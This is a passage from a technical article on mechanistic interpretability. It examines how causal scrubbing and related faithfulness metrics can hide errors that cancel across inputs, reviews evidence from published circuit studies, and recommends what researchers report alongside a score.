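*Causal Abstraction* also describes causal scrubbing within its framework, as a test of a much simpler model than the researcher's hypothesis. This model's three variables are the input, the output, and a switch that is on during a scrubbed run. When the switch is off, the output is whatever the network normally produces, and when it is on, the output follows the behaviour the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

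Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose swaps. A perfect result in this framework therefore shows that the network keeps its behaviour under those swaps, but not that each variable in the hypothesis has the same effects as its counterpart in the network.

For the graded version, the paper draws random inputs and scrubbed runs, sets Sim to 1 if the network and the three-variable model give equal outputs, and takes the mean. It describes this as equivalent to the proportion of performance that remains after scrubbing. But the mean is an agreement rate, which can differ considerably from loss recovered. In the offset example, if the behaviour to preserve is the network's own output, the agreement rate is 50% while loss recovered is 100%. If the behaviour is the correct answer, scrubbing raises the rate from 0% to 25%, because the swaps sometimes cancel the network's error.

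The two measures also differ when almost nothing can cancel. The parenthesis classifier is nearly always right, so the rate at which a scrubbed run agrees with it is almost the same as the scrubbed run's accuracy. In experiment 4, that accuracy is 82%, while the loss-recovered score is 72%. An agreement rate is easier to interpret than a loss, but it also needs a baseline, because shuffled outputs reach 61%.

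### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

The tests also give different answers because they check different variables. Exact abstraction checks every variable in the hypothesis after every allowed intervention, while IIA and causal scrubbing check only the final result. Locally consistent abstraction checks, one step at a time, whether computing a step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then computing the corresponding step in the hypothesis.

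Suppose a network adds two digits, multiplies the sum by zero and outputs the result. A researcher claims that the intermediate unit holds the digits' product. If the hypothesis also outputs 0, its IIA is 100%, and scrubbing can't change the loss.

This hypothesis fails exact abstraction, which requires a translation from the unit's activation to the product. No such translation exists, because the digit pairs (2, 6) and (4, 4) both give an activation of 8 but have different products, 12 and 16. The hypothesis fails the local test for the same reason.

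The local test gives the opposite results in the second case. Suppose two identical parts of a network each compute the correct answer $f(x)$, and the network outputs their average. The hypothesis includes only one part and treats its value as the output. On any ordinary input both parts hold the same value, so their average equals that value. The local test therefore detects no error if it takes all activations from the same input.

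An interchange intervention on the part in the hypothesis exposes the omission. The network outputs the average of $f(x')$ and $f(x)$, where $x'$ is the source input, but the hypothesis predicts $f(x')$. Causal scrubbing finds it by resampling the other part, which leaves an error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x') - f(x)\big).$$

If $f$ has variance $v$, the scrubbed loss under squared error is $v/2$ and the randomized loss is $2v$. The original loss is 0, so the hypothesis recovers 75% of the loss.

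| Hypothesis | Exact abstraction | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product before a constant output | Fails | 100% | Loss unchanged | Fails |
| One of two identical parts | Fails | Below 100% | 75% | Passes |
| Last entry irrelevant, in the offset example | Fails | Below 100% | 100% | Fails |

Exact abstraction is the strictest test in all three rows. Whether a researcher needs to be that strict depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who ignores the second part of the averaging network can still predict its output on ordinary inputs just as well, as long as the two parts keep agreeing. But editing the first part to change the network's answer would have only half the intended effect.

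## What per-example scores show in trained networks

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of cancellation in hand-written programs but makes no claim about how often it occurs in trained networks. Measuring that requires scores for individual inputs. Several studies of trained networks now provide such scores, although few were designed to detect cancellation.

### Induction heads

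Redwood Research's 2022 experiments on induction heads reported averages, but the losses show how much cancellation was possible. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", the head attends to what followed "Durs" the first time and makes "ley" more likely. The team studied a small transformer with two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. They scored only its predictions after tokens they had selected because induction is especially useful there.

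An attention head sets its attention by comparing a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions it attends to. Under the naive hypothesis, an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys depend only on an earlier head that records the previous token. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% under a refined hypothesis, which let the keys and queries depend on the last three tokens and allowed for several first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token. One more refinement raised the score to 89%.

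The zero point of this scale is the loss when the induction heads' outputs come from another text (0.213), not the randomized loss. The original loss was 0.160, so the scale spans only 0.053. Shuffled outputs would probably have a much higher loss, and using that as the zero point would push all the scores towards 100%.

The last three columns below follow from these losses and the scores. The limit comes from the earlier inequality, in which the mean absolute change exceeds the net change by at most twice the original loss.

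| Hypothesis | Score | Scrubbed loss | Net change in loss | Limit on mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 35% | 0.194 | 0.034 | 0.354 |
| Refined | 86% | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.327 |

No real hypothesis would come near these limits, because the replacements would have to make the model predict perfectly wherever it had been uncertain. But even a twentieth of the possible help would matter. If the replacements for the refined hypothesis lowered the loss by that much, mean help would be 0.008 and mean harm about 0.015, twice the net change.

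Redwood Research paired each text with one other text and reused the same pairs in every experiment to reduce noise in the comparisons. This design is well suited to comparing changes in loss example by example, but the published scores are averages.

### Path patching compares losses token by token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction in a model of the same design. They used the measure described earlier, which compares each pair of runs before averaging and so prevents cancellation across inputs. They call it the average unexplained effect:

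$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

Here $G(x_r)$ is the network's output on a reference input. $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ is its output when every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis receives a counterfactual input $x_c$ instead. The function $\delta$ measures how much the two outputs differ. The percentage score is 1 minus the ratio of the AUE to its value for a baseline hypothesis. In the induction experiments, the baseline hypothesis is that the induction heads don't matter.

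In the induction experiments, the "output" is the loss on the next token and $\delta$ is the absolute difference, so the test compares losses rather than full predictions. A path that only moves probability from one wrong token to another counts as unimportant. A separate experiment on GPT-2 used the KL divergence, which compares full predictions.

The two sets of experiments tested similar claims about induction:

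| Claim | Net change, selected tokens (Redwood) | Absolute change, all tokens (path patching) |
|---|---|---|
| Values depend only on the token | 90% | 64% |
| Queries depend only on the token | 51% | 49% |
| Keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% | 53% |
| All three | 35% | 28% |

The claim about keys was looser in the path-patching version, which let the previous-token head read any earlier token. A looser claim should score higher, yet this version scored 26 points lower. Cancellation could explain this, but so could the choice of tokens. Redwood Research found that its hypotheses got lower percentages when scored on all tokens, even with its own measure.

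Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They patched the paths through one induction head that their hypothesis left out, then marked the tokens in a news article where patching raised or lowered the loss. The article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" again. Patching weakens induction, so the patched model does better on "Jazz". It tends to do worse on words that do recur, such as "Newport" itself. In an average over the article, these increases and decreases in loss would offset each other. The markings show the direction of each change but not its size, so they demonstrate that cancellation occurs but not how much.

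The losses on repeated words also suggested a second mechanism, in which the head favours any word that has already appeared, regardless of the word before it. The hypothesis accounted for about 76% of the absolute change on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on tokens where copying any earlier word helps. (Both percentages are calculated from the team's averages.) Adding the paths for this "parroting" raised the overall score from 55.2% to 73.5%.

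Sometimes a researcher wants effects to cancel. For example, they might use prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger to find where the model stores facts about animals. Some components will simply favour common words. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, those components help on one version and hurt on the other, so their effects cancel in the average loss and the explanation can leave them out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe this use, but still recommend measures that prevent cancellation, such as the average KL divergence.

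### Scrubbing the name circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the 26-head name circuit in GPT-2 small, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He gave the paths outside the circuit a sentence with the same template but different names. In the first experiment, he left all the multilayer perceptrons intact, because the circuit paper makes no claims about them. In the second, he also restricted how information could reach the heads and pass between them.

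| Test | Average logit difference | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| First scrubbing experiment | 1.854 ± 2.127 | 50% ± 57 |
| Second scrubbing experiment | 0.831 ± 2.127 | 22% ± 64 |
| Mean ablation in the circuit paper | | 87% |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations across prompts. The repeated 2.127 may be a copying error, since the corresponding percentages differ. Variengien thought the gap between 50% and 87% arose because resampling did more damage than mean ablation, and because causal scrubbing tests paths whereas the earlier test removed whole heads. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

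With 100 samples, the standard error in the first experiment is about 6 percentage points, so the average is fairly well established. The spread is more puzzling, because scrubbing nearly doubled the standard deviation, which was about 1.1 in the original model, or around 30% of its mean. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

A wide spread doesn't establish cancellation, because it doesn't show how each prompt's score changed. If the original and scrubbed scores were normally distributed and independent, scrubbing would increase the logit difference on about 22% of prompts. If their correlation were 1 instead, it would increase the difference on about 3%. Both cases have the same averages and standard deviations, so distinguishing them requires the original and scrubbed scores for each prompt.

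A later review of the circuit paper gives a stronger hint. The reviewer, who had helped with the paper's rebuttals, says the circuit does poorly when one averages the absolute gap between its logit difference and the model's on each prompt. The review gives no figures, but cancelling errors would produce this pattern of a small average gap and a large average absolute gap.

### Faithfulness scores on single prompts

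In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined the same circuit in more detail. The study varied how researchers remove everything outside a circuit, and found that small choices changed the score considerably:

- Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
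- Removing components at every position in the sentence, instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them, lowered the score.
- Sentences that introduced the two names in one order scored higher than those with the other order.

Two other circuits were sensitive to the ablation method. In one task, a model names an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because every replacement came from an athlete in a different sport and the model named that sport instead. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson warn about, and it shows that a circuit's score depends on the false information the replacements introduce.

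These results concern unstable scores, which can occur without any cancellation. The study's scores for single prompts are more relevant to cancellation. For the name circuit, the middle half of these scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The study concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. It warned that a circuit with such a spread is partly optimized to balance very high scores against very low ones, and encouraged researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

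In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that this variation is "largely benign". They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, including choosing a singular or plural verb. Some sentences scored very poorly even when they found a separate circuit for each sentence. For one sentence, the relative error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but rose to about 80 with larger circuits.

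The cause was mostly the small denominators described earlier, since each score is divided by the strength of the full model's preference. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing, it tended to be larger on sentences where the model's preference was stronger, the opposite of the pattern in the relative errors.

This explains why the outliers are so large, but it doesn't rule out cancellation. If the model favors the correct name, as GPT-2 small nearly always does, a score above 100% means that the circuit favors it more strongly, however small the denominator. The percentages therefore show real surpluses on some prompts and shortfalls on others, but exaggerate their size. The undivided gap would measure their size better, but Wu and colleagues take its absolute value, which hides whether it is a surplus or a shortfall.

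They consider variation between sentence templates more serious. Different templates for the same task activated different circuits, and in GPT-2 small, the circuits for two groups of verb-task templates had almost no connections in common. A circuit that describes only some of the templates can therefore get a respectable average score over all of them.

Unreliable scores also affect which circuit a researcher chooses. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran automated searches with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size on new data. Sometimes the faithfulness score ranked a worse circuit above a better one that the search had already found. For one search method under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit in these misranked pairs performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new data.

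### The worst inputs for published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. They tested the name circuit, a circuit that completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of its next argument (the docstring task), and a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs and calculated the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for all one million pairs.

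| Circuit | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The study emphasizes the extremes, but the name circuit also fit poorly on typical pairs. Half of the pairs had a KL divergence of at least 5.12. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.12 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of only 0.6%. The test was harsher than the one in the circuit paper, because the replacement sentences could change the place and the object as well as the names, and because KL divergence covers every possible next token rather than just two names.

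Some failures followed a pattern. The name circuit did worst on sentences in which someone gives a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, whose argument "file" then appeared in the circuit's answer. The year circuit had no comparable failures, since its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

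These results show that the circuits fit some inputs much worse than others. They can't show gains on some inputs offsetting losses on others, because the KL divergence is never negative.

Sampling also can't rule out a worse input that nobody has tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks circuits that provably stay close to the model on every input in a continuous region. Its definition requires

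$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ in the region, where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ is the model's output and $\delta$ is the allowed difference. If the output is a single number and the loss is absolute error, no input's loss can then change by more than $\delta$, so cancellation can't hide a larger error. But the guarantee holds for one fixed set of values outside the circuit, whereas causal scrubbing tries many. Its regions are typically small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, so it covers much less than all the inputs of a task.

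### Good performance or a good match

A circuit that scores above 100% performs better than the full model on the chosen metric. That is a success if the goal is performance, but an error if the goal is to explain the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) uses separate measures for the two goals. It provides standard tasks and public leaderboards for methods that locate circuits and causal variables.

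For circuits, the benchmark calculates a faithfulness score $f$ at a series of circuit sizes $k$, from none of the model to all of it. It then summarizes the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The Pythia circuit mentioned earlier, which scored 3.48, would add 3.48 to the CPR curve at its size but also 2.48 to the CMD curve.

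In the earlier example, three name movers each add 2 to the correct name's lead and two negative heads each subtract 1. If a method adds the name movers first, the circuits score 50%, 100%, 150%, 125% and 100% as they grow. Averaged over the five sizes, CPR is 1.05 and CMD is 0.25. If the method instead adds one name mover, then both negative heads, then the other two name movers, the scores are 50%, 25%, 0%, 50% and 100%, so CPR falls to 0.45 and CMD rises to 0.55.

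The second method does worse on both measures even though it found the negative heads sooner. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for this reason, since CMD is supposed to reward methods that find components with any strong effect, including negative ones. But a small circuit with both negative heads and only one name mover does behave differently from the model, and CMD measures how closely each circuit matches the model rather than how well a method ranks the components.

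CMD takes the absolute value of the gap from 100% faithfulness at each circuit size, so a surplus at one size can't offset a shortfall at another. Surpluses and shortfalls on different inputs can still cancel if the faithfulness score is computed from averages. A circuit whose surpluses and shortfalls balance then scores 100% and adds nothing to CMD.

### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

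In the toy examples of cancellation, the replacements corrected some of the model's errors and introduced others. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the same pattern in trained models. They separated the prompts the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and measured how often a circuit gives the model's answer in each group. On prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit counts as matching only if it gives the same wrong answer.

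GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the published name circuit had an average faithfulness score of 95.6%. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two possible names, the circuit chose the right name whenever it disagreed with a wrong answer. The table converts the agreement rates into approximate numbers of prompts.

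| Replacement | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 500 | 750 | −250 |
| Resampling ablation | 8,700 | 525 | +8,200 |

With mean ablation, the circuit changes about 1,250 answers, but most of the changes cancel, so its overall accuracy differs from the model's by only a quarter of a percentage point. With resampling, which causal scrubbing uses, the circuit makes about 17 correct answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrects, so cancellation has little effect on the accuracy. The circuit can correct at most 884 answers because the model makes few errors. A low original loss similarly limits the possible improvement when the score is loss recovered.

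The docstring task leaves more room for a circuit's answers to differ from the model's, because the model, a four-layer transformer, gets 35% of prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored circuits by the average margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. When they replaced everything outside the published docstring circuit with constants optimized to match the model's predictions, the circuit scored 99.8%. But it gave the same answer as the model on only 81.6% of the prompts the model got right and 42.5% of those it got wrong, so the two differed on about 32% of all prompts.

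This is clear evidence of cancellation. On about 12% of all prompts, a right answer became wrong, so the margin fell from positive to negative. The average margin stayed almost the same, so the margin must have risen on other prompts. Agreement rates don't measure the size of these changes, and some may have been small. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, where a slight change can reverse the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but the gaps for the name circuit persisted.

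Per-example scores also helped identify some of the components that the name circuit was missing. On a new test set, adding 63 head outputs at particular positions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on examples the model got wrong, and lowered it only from 99.3% to 98.9% on examples the model got right. Because the circuit now made many of the model's mistakes, its accuracy fell from about 99.2% to 98.3%, and a researcher who judged the additions by accuracy alone would have rejected them.

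Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object in the sentence. In 107 of 137 cases, replacing the information the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the correct name. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that objects affect the answer through parts of the model outside the circuit, but it doesn't show that romance plays a role.

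### Which studies demonstrate cancellation

| Study | Evidence about individual inputs | Cancellation across inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's induction experiments | None, only average losses | Possible but not shown |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Loss rises on some tokens and falls on others | Demonstrated, size unknown |
| Variengien's scrubbing experiments | Wide spread, without paired changes | Not shown |
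| *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* | Scores above and below 100% | Demonstrated, but the percentages exaggerate its size |
| uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | Large differences in KL divergence | Not shown, only uneven fit |
| Wu and colleagues | Gaps without a sign | Not shown, only uneven fit |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right answers lost and wrong ones corrected | Demonstrated, measured in answers |

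Only the evidence from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is about changes in loss. They use path patching, a simple form of causal scrubbing, so their evidence comes closest to showing cancellation in a loss-recovered score. The other two demonstrations use logit differences, margins or answers. Together, the three show that errors cancel in trained networks, but none measures how many percentage points this adds to a causal scrubbing score.

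### What to report with a score

A researcher who has run causal scrubbing already has most of the numbers a reader needs to detect cancellation. A report should include:

- **The original and scrubbed losses.** The original loss limits how much help the average can conceal. Raw losses also put a percentage in perspective. The reviewer of the name circuit gives the example of a model with a loss of 2.1, a random baseline of 10 and a scrubbed loss of 2.6. The score is 93.7%, but a model a hundredth of the size might also have a loss of 2.6.
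- **The baseline.** The report should give the loss at the zero point and explain how the researcher obtained it. Shuffled outputs, a constant guess and resampled induction heads give very different scales.
- **The distribution of changes in loss.** This means the change for each input and each draw, before any averaging. Mean harm and mean help are the minimum, and a histogram or a set of percentiles would also reveal rare failures. Separate results for inputs that the model gets right and wrong would show whether the replacements are correcting its mistakes.
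- **A comparison of outputs.** The KL divergence between the original and scrubbed predictions, calculated separately for each draw, catches changes that leave the loss alone. For tasks with a few possible answers, agreement rates on the model's right and wrong answers are easier to interpret.

The report also needs to state how many independent draws it used. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many a researcher needs to put a reliable upper limit on a percentile. The largest of 59 independent draws has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. The same reasoning gives 299 draws for the 99th percentile. Combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacements gives a million pairs but far fewer independent draws, because each input appears in 1,000 pairs.

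For the refined induction hypothesis, such a report would give an original loss of 0.160, a scrubbed loss of 0.167 and a baseline of 0.213 with the induction heads resampled. If it also gave a mean harm of 0.015 and a mean help of 0.008, as in the invented case above, a reader could calculate that counting only the harm would lower the score from 86% to 71%. The output comparison would then help show whether the harm came from a few tokens such as "Newport" or from changes throughout the text.
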